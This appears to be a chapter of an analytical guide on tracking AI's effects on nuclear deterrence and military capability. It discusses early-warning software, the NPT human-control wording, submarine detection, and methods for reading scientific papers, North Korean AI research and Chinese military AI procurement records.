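Compute thresholds are still a reasonable way to choose which new models to test first, because few developers can afford the largest training runs. To avoid the problem the GAO found, a government should state which ability it is worried about, why it expects models above the threshold to have it, and when it will check again. Large-scale computing is almost useless as a sign that a country is building nuclear weapons, because its commercial uses are so common.

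### AI in warning and nuclear command

In states that already have nuclear weapons, AI's most immediate role is handling information. Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect missile launches, and people then decide what the signals mean. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI could help by combining data from many sensors, comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detecting a faulty sensor. In 2024, the American company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude.

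These are sensible uses, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm of one has been false, and developers have no recordings of a real attack to train software on. Suppose new software correctly dismissed 99 out of 100 false alarms. After seeing it be right 99 times, an officer might find it harder to doubt the one false alarm it let through. Agahi adds that software may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political situation that would show whether it was an attack.

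Public statements show that American nuclear forces use AI, but not how much their decisions depend on it. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which controls those forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about using them to analyse large amounts of data, not to launch weapons.

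Few scholars favour automating nuclear use, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). However, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In 2019, the American writers Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI.

A promise to keep a human in the loop rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but not most other uses of AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that leaders may depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they can't do without them. Analysts would therefore learn more from exercises than from promises. Useful signs would include officers practising without the software, rules for what to do when its output conflicts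 with a sensor reading, and any change in how long leaders have to decide.

### Human control at the 2026 treaty review

Governments had a chance to endorse human control over nuclear weapons at the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and those that have them promise to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties review it every five years. The first draft of the 2026 outcome document mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and reducing the risks that emerging technologies pose to nuclear command, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Both references were gone by the fourth revision, on 22 May, though milder wording remained about discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

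*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the idea had broad support, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea, but that Russia called the reference unnecessary. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. The United States said it would have accepted the fourth revision, which omitted the language, but this doesn't show that it wanted the language removed.

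The conference then ended without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over a paragraph on Iran. The next review is due in 2031. The deletion is poor evidence that Russia plans to automate its nuclear forces, because a government may reject such wording just to avoid outside scrutiny. The deleted wording would have given inspectors no way to check how any country used AI.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

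Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. States protect this ability by hiding some missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. If AI helped a rival find these missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack. It might then build more, keep them on higher alert or plan to fire them sooner.

A rival would have to find all of a country's submarines at once. Suppose the country keeps six at sea, and the rival has a 90% chance of locating each one at a given moment. If the chances are independent, the rival would find all six only about 53% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, it would miss at least one about 6% of the time, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

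In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offered a real improvement in detection, and that improvement was incremental. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive an attack today.

Pimpale (2026) is more worried than Sanchez, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm another. Pimpale expects AI to speed up research and so produce better sensors, more accurate missiles and stronger missile defences. The two views are compatible, because Sanchez judges particular technologies in the near term while Pimpale considers what a much more capable AI might invent. Sanchez's conclusion is the better guide to present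 forces, but it could quickly become outdated if AI-driven research produced a new kind of sensor.

Missile trucks may be easier to find than submarines, because satellites can see roads. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses a proposal to track mobile launchers with satellites that pass every 24 minutes and drones that watch from a distance. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres between passes, so the drones would have to fill the gaps, possibly over hostile territory. Defenders can also use tunnels, camouflage and decoys. Strong evidence of a tracking capability would be repeated exercises in which a military followed many real launchers for days while their crews tried to hide.

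### BASIC's map of 22 trends

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, has published one of the few public lists of what to watch across the whole nuclear field. *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements* (Spedding, 2024) began with a survey of 22 technological trends, which interviews with experts helped refine. Spedding graded how each trend might affect nuclear weapons themselves, the verification of arms control agreements, and the conditions for negotiating them, on a scale from "somewhat influential" through "influential" and "very influential" to "step-change".

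| Trend | Grade and area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber operations | Step-change (negotiation) | Results of a U.S. government competition; AI security agents on sale |
| AI-generated media | Step-change (negotiation) | AI-made effects in films or games; a reputable outlet apologising for an AI-generated story |
| Room-temperature superconductors | Step-change (negotiation) | New scientific papers |
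| Digital twins (detailed virtual copies of physical systems) | Very influential (weapons, verification) | Common use in running reactors |
| Metamaterials (structures that bend light or sound in unusual ways) | Very influential (verification) | Use on telescopes |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Very influential (negotiation) | A jump in investment; medical approval of wearable or implanted devices |
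| Lethal autonomous weapons | Very influential (negotiation) | An agreed definition; drones that use facial recognition to catch criminals or watch for crime in several cities |
| Autonomous nuclear reactors | Influential (all three) | Better tests, then deployment, of Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile |
| Autonomous underwater operations | Influential (weapons) | Fully autonomous inspection and maintenance in the oil and gas industry; orders for more than ten vehicles |
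| 3D printing | Influential (verification); somewhat influential (weapons) | Approval for critical reactor parts; more export-control breaches that involve it |
| AI advice for civilian purposes | Influential (negotiation) | AI "board members"; AI legal and policy advice for governments |
| AI advice for military purposes | Influential (negotiation) | Tactical advisers in tests, then in the field; legal advice for commanders; strategic analysis |
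| High-temperature superconductors | Influential (negotiation) | Trends in the temperatures at which they work |
| AI-designed materials | Somewhat influential (weapons) | Approval of one for use in reactors |
| High-entropy alloys (blends of several metals) | Somewhat influential (weapons) | Bulk manufacture; commercial use |
| MAX-phase materials (heat-resistant ceramics) | Somewhat influential (weapons) | Bulk manufacture; approval for reactors |
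| Biocompatible materials | Somewhat influential (negotiation) | More biomedical engineering graduates |
| Solid-state batteries | Somewhat influential (negotiation) | Batteries built into the structure of drones |

There is no separate grade for the other four trends: autonomous decision-making, quantum computing, self-assembling materials and the fastest supercomputers. Autonomous decision-making is still central to the findings, because Spedding expects it to drive much of the change in cyber and underwater operations. The grading is also not entirely consistent, since metamaterials are listed under "very influential" but described in the explanation as a "step-change".

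The grades describe how much a trend would matter if it reached its full potential, not how likely it is to do so. Room-temperature superconductors have the highest grade, although Spedding thinks making one may be close to impossible. Spedding concludes that new technology will greatly change the world around nuclear weapons but not the weapons themselves.

Most of the indicators measure civilian progress rather than weapons work. A nuclear analyst would learn almost nothing from a rise in biomedical engineering graduates. More export-control breaches involving 3D printing would be much better evidence, as would a navy's large order for underwater vehicles. Some indicators have also become outdated since 2024. The cyber competition was due to finish in 2025, and Strategic Command describes AI as integral to its work, which suggests that AI may already be used for strategic analysis.

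Spedding also recommended that Canada, whose defence department funded the study, set up a group of outside experts for each important technology. The groups would meet once or twice a year and publish their findings. That schedule suits alloys and batteries better than AI, which changes faster.

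## Reading scientific papers and patents

Researchers usually publish their results years before anyone has a product to sell or a weapon to test, so papers and patents are often the first public evidence of a new technology. They also name the authors and their employers, and sometimes the funder. The few that matter are hard to find among so many. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws on a database of more than 287 million publications, according to the *Documentation* for its Map of Science.

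### From a search to a few papers worth reading

Analysts usually work through seven steps. Suppose they want to know which institutes in a country study drone swarms.

Analysts begin by listing search terms. "Drone swarm" would miss papers on "cooperative control of multiple vehicles", while "swarm" alone would return papers about bees. Analysts can check for missed papers by seeing whether the search finds ones they already know about, and for irrelevant papers by reading a random sample of the results. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that keyword searches take a lot of time to develop and maintain, and can become outdated. If engineers adopt a new name for swarms, an old search will show a decline in a field that may be growing.

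Next, the analysts collect papers and patents in the original languages. International databases have gaps. ETO's map, for example, leaves out publications that appear only in China-based journals. Such gaps can make a busy institute look idle, so analysts should be suspicious of an institute with hundreds of scientists and almost no papers. Patents cover some inventions that never appeared in a journal, but most patent offices wait about 18 months before publishing an application. Applicants also don't normally have to build an invention before applying.

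The analysts then classify what they have found, for example by subject and by whether the work was a simulation or a physical experiment. People can do this by hand for a few hundred papers, but for more they need software, and its settings affect the result. On ETO's map, for example, a group of papers counts as computer vision research if as few as 10% of its recent articles are about computer vision. Two people can test a classification by sorting the same hundred papers separately and seeing where they disagree with each other or with the software.

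Analysts then have to work out which names refer to the same institution or person. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI 2024) keeps a dictionary of more than 2,000 institutions for this. It counts papers from Raytheon, RTX and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney together, because all three are now one company. People are harder to match, especially where a few surnames are very common or a name has several English spellings. An author who seems to publish on both cancer surgery and missile guidance is probably two people. If one author stops publishing in the year that another with a similar name starts, they may be the same person. Researchers can register for a permanent identifier called an ORCID iD, but many have not.

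After settling the names, analysts map who writes with whom and who cites whom. Co-authors have usually worked together, whereas a researcher can cite somebody without contacting them. Some co-authorship is nominal, such as when people who attended the same event sign a summary of it, so a link that depends on one such paper deserves little weight.

Analysts then measure growth. The number of scientific publications worldwide doubles roughly every 15 years, according to ASPI, which is nearly 5% a year. A subject that grows by 5% is therefore only keeping pace, so analysts need to look at its share of all papers as well as the number. Databases also take time to add new papers, which makes the count for the latest year or two look lower than it was. If every subject seems to decline in the same year, the cause is probably the database.

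Finally, analysts read the papers that stand out. Software can count papers on drone swarms, but someone has to read them to learn whether the drones flew or were only simulated. Analysts risk choosing only papers that fit a suspicion. If everything on the reading list points to a weapon, they should add a few papers picked at random from the same institutes.

### Maps of science and automatic forecasts

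Keyword searches find only subjects that somebody has thought to look for. CSET also uses software to sort papers into clusters. ETO's *Map of Science*, last updated on 15 October 2026, has nearly 92,000 clusters. Papers tend to share a cluster if they cite each other or have similar titles and abstracts. ETO acknowledges in *Big changes to the Map of Science* that an earlier version, which used citations alone, sometimes grouped papers on wildly different subjects.

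For each cluster, the map lists the leading authors and institutions, the share of papers with an author from industry, and the number of patents that cite the research. It also rates how fast the cluster has grown over three years compared with the others. A statistical model forecasts whether the cluster will grow by at least 8% a year for the next three years. The model predicts this growth for about 5% of clusters, or roughly 4,600, so analysts still have many to choose from. It makes no forecast for clusters with fewer than 20 articles in the past year, which excludes some of the newest subjects.

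The map contains no classified or other unpublished research, so it is better for finding civilian work that a weapons programme could use than for finding the programme itself.

American intelligence agencies tried to automate this kind of scanning in the 2010s. Their research-funding body, IARPA, announced a programme called FUSE in September 2011 (ODNI, *IARPA Launches New Program*, 2011). Its hypothesis was that a new technical capability leaves traces in public papers and patents as it emerges (IARPA, *FUSE*). The software was supposed to read papers and patents in English and Chinese, nominate subjects for experts to examine, and supply evidence for each one.

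*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes a system of this kind from the defence company BAE Systems, with more than 200 indicators. Some track how many organisations use a technical term each year. Others track wording, since inventors who write "we used" a device treat it as more mature than those who contrast it with older ones. Analysing wording also helps with Chinese patents, which lack the references to earlier inventions that ordinary citation analysis needs.

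The system predicted which terms would become much more common in patents three years later. In English, about 52% of the terms it picked became much more common, and it found about 49% of all the terms that did. In Chinese, the figures were 61% and 47%. Babko-Malaya and colleagues say the Chinese picks were right more often mostly because a larger share of Chinese terms were rising anyway.

The system would help an analyst shorten a reading list, but it would be a poor source of warnings because it missed half of the terms that became popular. Its strongest predictor was past growth in a term's use, so it was least likely to help with surprises. It also predicted the popularity of words, and inventors may talk a great deal about something that never becomes a weapon.

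Other research from the period supports reading whole papers instead of relying on titles, authors and citations. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, compared the two approaches using 3.8 million complete articles and 48 million catalogue records. The complete articles gave better predictions of which concepts would spread, despite being far fewer, and combining them with the records gave the best predictions.

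### What a share of highly cited papers shows

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in 74 technologies, many of them with military uses. For each technology, ASPI counts papers from the past five years that are among the 10% most cited of their year. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and each author's share equally among their employers.

In the 2026 edition, China led in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*. ASPI saw a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in 41 of them, up from 33. It rates the risk as high when the leading country has at least three times as many highly cited papers as the next one and at least eight of the top ten institutions. Advanced robotics and the operation of autonomous systems both moved into the high-risk group.

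A lead of this size is strong evidence that a country has money and trained people in a field, weaker evidence of what it will be able to build in ten years, and very weak evidence of what its armed forces have now. The Strategist likewise describes the tracker as a measure of a country's research effort, not of its current level. Lin, an expert quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, gives the example of advanced aircraft engines, where China ranks first in research, but warns that papers do not necessarily turn into engineering or manufacturing skill.

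ASPI has also called highly cited research a leading indicator of a country's "strategic intent". This is an overstatement, because scientists go into batteries and machine learning for the jobs and grants, regardless of what their military wants.

Iran is the tracker's best example of papers preceding weapons. It ranked fourth in highly cited research on drones, swarms and collaborative robots between 2011 and 2015, well before its drones became famous. But The Strategist chose this example when the outcome was already known. To know how good a warning the ranking was, someone would have to check how many of the countries that ranked fourth in a technology went on to build it. Iran has also ranked third for a decade in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets submarines stay submerged for weeks. That is a good reason to look for tests of such an engine, but it doesn't show that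 Iran has one.

Citation counts can also mislead because researchers everywhere prefer to cite work from their own country. In *Paper tiger*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined citations to articles in 461 leading journals. They measured home bias by subtracting a country's share of the world's papers from the share of its citations that come from home. China had the largest bias of any major country by this measure. After they corrected for it, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

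Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. To estimate how often Chinese papers would cite each other by chance, they randomly shuffled the citations among tens of millions of papers, keeping the publication years and the number of citations the same. Then they divided the real figure by the random one. China's home bias was no stronger than that of other major countries, and it was falling.

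The choice between subtracting and dividing explains much of the disagreement. In the table below, the first and third columns of figures come from Qiu and colleagues, and the other two follow from those by arithmetic.

| Country | Citations from home | Share of world's papers | Bias by subtraction | Bias by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 times |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 times |
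| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 times |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | About 15 times |

Subtraction makes China look the most biased of the four, while division makes it look less biased than India or Iran. As China's share of the world's papers grows, the difference can rise while the ratio falls, so Qiu and colleagues could find a growing bias and Deng and colleagues a shrinking one. Deng and Ma work for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has an interest in the result, but their point about size is sound.

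*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that other countries cite Chinese work less than expected and American work more. If some of these less-cited Chinese papers are good, discounting citations from China makes the ranking less accurate. An analyst can reasonably use the tracker to decide which fields to examine, but small differences in rank mean little.

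### Two studies of North Korean AI research

Analysts of North Korea depend heavily on scientific papers because they have few other public sources. 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, published two studies of its AI research in 2024. One counted papers and mapped their authors, and the other examined a few papers closely.

For the count, 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* used about 800 search terms from North Korea's technical standards and the index of an AI textbook. The list left out vague terms such as "domain knowledge" but included statistical methods also common outside AI, so some results were not really about AI. 38 North also had to correct records in which the database labelled South Korean institutions as North Korean.

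The search found 161 papers from North Korea between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. North Korea ranked 145th among 160 countries, with about as many papers as Togo. But the database omitted the country's domestic journals, including *Information Science*, which published the paper most relevant to weapons.

North Koreans wrote papers with researchers at 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, many of them at universities near the North Korean border. The United Nations had restricted scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, and several of the Chinese universities are on an American trade blacklist because of their links to China's armed forces. 38 North found no sign that the joint AI research had direct military applications.

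In one of these papers, from 2017, four North Korean, Chinese and US-based researchers used a neural network to control an electric motor without a sensor. They intended it for the joints of industrial robots, but similar motors can drive machine tools and drones. The four had published a paper in 2016 that acknowledged the same Chinese grants, so they may have finished the 2017 work before the ban.

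The closer study, 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, used a paper on arranging fuel in a nuclear reactor as its civilian example. Operators place fuel rods with different properties so that none overheats and the reactor produces as much power as possible. There are far too many arrangements to try them all. In the paper, Ho Il Mun and So Chol of Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many arrangements, keeps the best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. They reported that their version was faster and more effective than the others they compared it with. They have mostly studied 1,000-megawatt reactors, and have also worked on burnup, the way fuel changes as a reactor uses it.

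The military example was a 2022 paper on a simulated battle by Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The reward depended on three things:

- whether the program won the battle;
- the number of shells that landed on the enemy, divided by the number fired;
- how long the program survived, divided by the length of the battle.

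Suppose the program fires 40 shells, lands 10 of them, and survives for 30 minutes of a one-hour battle that it loses. It scores 0 for the outcome, 0.25 for accuracy and 0.5 for survival. The accuracy and survival scores are useful in training because they distinguish a narrow defeat from a heavy one, while the outcome score is the same for every defeat. The weights given to the three scores would also matter, since a program rewarded mainly for survival might learn to hide, but 38 North does not report them.

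The researchers cited a study of simulated air combat. Its lead author, Jian Yao, has links to a Chinese military research institution and has also written about missile defence. 38 North thought it plausible that North Korea wanted a simulation for military use. The table includes a grade for this and each of the other main inferences.

| Evidence | Inference | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
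| Few papers in international journals | North Korea has little AI ability | Weak | The database omits domestic journals, and papers are a poor measure of skill |
| About 70 papers with Chinese co-authors | Cooperation continued after the 2016 ban | Strong | There are many papers over seven years, though a few may report older work |
| Fuel-loading paper | North Korean scientists can apply machine learning to reactor simulations | Strong | They did so, and an international journal published the result |
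| The simulated reactor's size | North Korea plans to build one like it | Weak | Several foreign reactors of that size could have served as a model |
| Knowledge of burnup | The scientists help to make plutonium for bombs | Weak | Civilian operators need the same calculations |
| Three reward terms | The simulation represents a small battle with shellfire | Strong | The terms count shells and survival time |
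| Three reward terms | The army uses the simulation | Weak | A tank video game could keep score in the same way |
| Citation of Yao | The researchers knew of Chinese military research | Strong | They cited it |
| Citation of Yao | Chinese military scientists helped them | Weak | The study was published on an international platform |
| A matching name in a database | Ri worked with Chinese scientists | Weak | Two people may have the same name |

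In the last row, 38 North states its conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows. The North Korean journal gives no details about Ri. A database lists a Ri Jonghyok at Kim Il Sung University who wrote papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. One of those scientists has links to China Unicom, a company under American financial restrictions. But Ri is a very common surname, and the spelling of the given name differs slightly. A shared email address or a list of publications would settle whether the two are the same person.

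The Korean title is also somewhat ambiguous. Its phrase for the simulation, 전투유희, literally means "combat game", which could describe either a military exercise or a computer game.

Later evidence suggests that the low number of North Korean papers understates the country's talent. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that a Pyongyang journal published an in-depth paper on generative AI in January 2024, and that students from two North Korean universities had taken the top four places in an international programming competition.

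On 29 October 2026, Kim Jong Un visited an exhibition of drones, including attack and multipurpose models, and called for "absolute superiority" in the technology, according to *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones* (Reddy, 2026). *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he also urged greater military use of AI. Like his 2025 instructions, these statements are strong evidence of what Kim wants but only weak evidence about the 2022 simulation, because the army could pursue AI drones without ever having used Ri and Hwang's work.

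### More papers, and more noise

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science often post their papers on the website arXiv before other scientists have reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and about 40% a year from 2024 to 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which make some kinds of research faster and easier.

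From 1 October 2026, arXiv applied a new limit on how fast any submitter can post papers, which it described as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

With this growth, a subject that weapons analysts follow can gain papers while its share of all submissions falls. If a subject went from 100 papers in September 2024 to 180 in September 2026, it grew by 80%, but its share fell from 0.49% to 0.45%. Far more subjects would also pass ETO's threshold of 8% annual growth if the whole literature began to grow as fast as arXiv. The new limit may also distort the figures, since a productive group that has to delay its papers could seem to be losing interest in a subject.

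AI can also damage citation maps by inventing references. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as citations of papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension from arXiv. Software that accepts these citations without checking them may create links between researchers who have never read each other's work. Analysts can catch many fake references by using a computer to check quickly that each cited paper exists.

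The number of papers is becoming a weaker sign of effort, because a paper no longer has to take months of work. Analysts should give more weight to things that still take a lot of time or money, such as experiments with real equipment, data that other laboratories have reproduced, and teams that have worked together for years.

### When a field stops publishing

When researchers seem to have stopped publishing, analysts need to confirm that they have before drawing any conclusion. The researchers may have moved to a domestic journal, renamed their subject or begun to spell their own names differently. The database may also be out of date, so analysts can check whether similar institutes seem to have stopped publishing too.

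They should then ask how surprising the gap is. If a group has averaged six papers a year and its papers appear at random times, the chance that it publishes nothing for a year is only about 1 in 400. For a group that averages one paper every two years, the chance that it publishes nothing for two years is about 37%. Papers often appear in bunches, when a project ends, so long gaps are somewhat more common than this calculation suggests.

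38 North describes a case where a gap in publication means very little, because one paper is too little to establish a normal rate. In June 2019, two researchers in Pyongyang and one at a university campus in South Korea published a joint paper on software that reads printed Chinese characters. They said they planned to work on verifying signatures next, but the database contains no later paper by them.

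If the silence is real and surprising, analysts can learn more by following the individual authors. Some may still be publishing on other subjects, which suggests that only the one project has ended or is no longer being published. If everyone at an institute stops publishing at once, the cause is more likely to be a new rule or a reorganisation than a series of individual decisions. None of this establishes why the work stopped appearing.

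When a research group stops publishing, analysts become less certain of its capability. Its last papers show the minimum it could do at the time, and its members probably still have that ability. The lower end of the estimate should therefore stay about the same while the team remains together, and the upper end should rise each year to allow for progress that outsiders can't see.

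## Reading company claims, purchases and supply chains

A weapons laboratory can forbid its scientists to publish, but it still needs computers, software and aircraft, which outside companies often supply. Buyers and sellers both leave records, but analysts can't treat these as plain accounts of what a weapon can do, because buyers usually describe what they hope to get and sellers describe what they hope customers will believe.

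| Source | What it can show | What often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tender (request for proposals) | Somebody wants a function and may pay for it | It may never lead to a purchase |
| Contract award | The winner, and often the price | The product may arrive late, fail or go unused |
| Company filing | Owners, capital, sometimes military income | The real owners may be several companies away |
| Job advertisement | Skills a company wants | Companies advertise posts they never fill |
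| Brochure or arms-fair stand | What the seller thinks buyers want | A plan can look just like a product |
| Chip sales and data-centre construction | Who could train or run large models | The user may be in another country |
| Downloads of an open-weight model | Rough popularity | One user may download it many times, or pass one copy to thousands |
| Sanctions and export-licence lists | Whom a government suspects | New companies are missing |

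To get from an idea to a fielded weapon, an armed force has to want something, buy it, receive it, get it to work and use it. A tender is evidence that the force wants the weapon and a contract is evidence that it is buying it, but neither is evidence that the weapon has been delivered, works or has been used.

### Two studies of Chinese military contracts

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their tenders and contract awards online. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the Map of Science, has used them for a series of studies.

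The earliest of these studies, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), examined how the PLA was adopting AI in practice. The team sifted thousands of contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* (2021). They selected 343 for AI-related equipment, all published in 2020 by PLA units and state-owned defence companies. They sorted these by hand into seven kinds of application and used an AI research assistant to check the sorting. More than a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, including swarms of drones. Some units were buying ready-made drones and surveillance software. The study is now mainly useful as history, because it predates the boom in language models and can't show what the PLA wants from them.

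*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is a study of who wins China's AI-related defence contracts. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The researchers collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, then sorted the results both by checking the titles against a longer list of keywords and by asking a language model whether each notice fitted their definition of AI-related. Where the two methods disagreed, a person decided.

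This is a sensible way to handle thousands of documents, but its criteria are very broad. The title keywords include "data", "server", "analysis" and "experiment". The definition covers anything that may involve AI, including hardware that may enable it, so a server or a simple drone could count. If the keywords and the model made the same mistake, no person would review that notice, although the researchers did check a sample by hand.

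The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parent companies'. The table's first two figures for state-owned companies are calculated from other figures in the study.

| Kind of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
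| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that declare no state owner | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Companies that declare no state owner, which the study calls nontraditional vendors, won nearly half of these contracts, but state-owned companies received about 63% of the disclosed money. An analyst could therefore describe either group as leading China's military AI, depending on whether they counted contracts or money.

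The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision-support software. Other suppliers sold drones, drone simulators and data analysis systems.

A company the study calls "nontraditional" is not necessarily independent of the state, because the study relied on what companies say about themselves. Ownership is also hard to trace. For example, the AI company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners turned out to include iFlytek executives.

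Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned companies won 63%. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign of real competition, though they warn that each notice names only the three best bids. The comparison also includes only suppliers that had won at least twice, which raises every group's success rate.

The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study gives 16%. The PLA may have bought more AI, but the increase could also come from publishing more of its purchases or putting fashionable words such as "intelligent" in more titles.

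### What the army wants, and what it keeps secret

The newest study in the series, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers requests instead of awards. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The PLA asked for software to help commanders make decisions, tools for finding ships and submarines, systems for making and detecting deepfakes, and cameras that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

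Most budgets were small, and many requests gave suppliers only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely and probably doesn't expect every project to succeed. They found no requests for major weapons systems and had no information on whether the products worked or any unit adopted them.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give the share of requests that led to contracts. The requests include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so one purchase may appear more than once, and the PLA may not publish every award. Totals also depend on how the records are searched. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) reports 1,617 tenders flagged with two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence", in a collection of more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020.

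Secrecy hides more purchases than the search misses, because none of the studies includes classified contracts. The 2,090 award notices that gave a value add up to $535.5 million over two years. If China spends about $300 billion a year on its armed forces, that is less than a thousandth of its military spending over that period. Probasco and colleagues also think the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to attract commercial companies it has not worked with before, so public records probably overstate the share of small, experimental software projects and understate the share of weapons. Finding no AI-guided missile among 9,000 requests is almost no evidence that China isn't developing one.

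Readers can't check the quotations from the requests, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds references to them. An analyst who finds an important tender should save a dated copy at once.

### A claim in a brochure

Arms companies write about products they can sell, and some of their claims are true. *Human-Machine Teaming*, a paper by the British arm of the French defence company Thales, ends by inviting readers to visit the company at DSEI, a London arms fair. The paper is good practice material for analysts because it mixes several kinds of statement.

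| What Thales writes | Kind of statement | What would make it evidence of a tested function |
|---|---|---|
| It already uses teaming in its systems | Sales claim | A named system and a task that person and machine share |
| Armed forces are already trialling teaming | Report of tests, without details | Date, conditions, who ran the trial, results with and without AI |
| AI can speed up decisions | General claim about AI | Measured times and error rates for trained operators |
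| It is developing common frameworks for testing | Work in progress | A finished framework that somebody has used |
| Old equipment makes AI hard to install | Admission of a difficulty | Examples from particular installations |

In its paper, Thales names no trial, system or measurement. The U.S. Air Force's October test of an uncrewed wingman gives outsiders more definite evidence to debate, because it involved a named fighter, a named drone and orders that the drone's software carried out.

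Thales, like the British Ministry of Defence, defines teaming loosely. Its definition includes cases where people make all the key decisions and AI offers recommendations or helps with processing, so even if Thales' claim that it already uses teaming is true, readers may learn very little from it. Elsewhere in the paper, the company writes that turning teaming into an operational capability will take sustained investment. Both statements can be true if simple functions are in service and more ambitious ones are not, but a reader can't tell which functions are in service.

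Analysts usually trust a company's admissions more than its boasts, but the difficulties Thales admits in this paper also support a request for more spending on research and testing, which it could sell. The paper is decent evidence of what the company thinks the British government wants to buy and of the problems its engineers expect. It gives no basis for assigning a technology readiness level.

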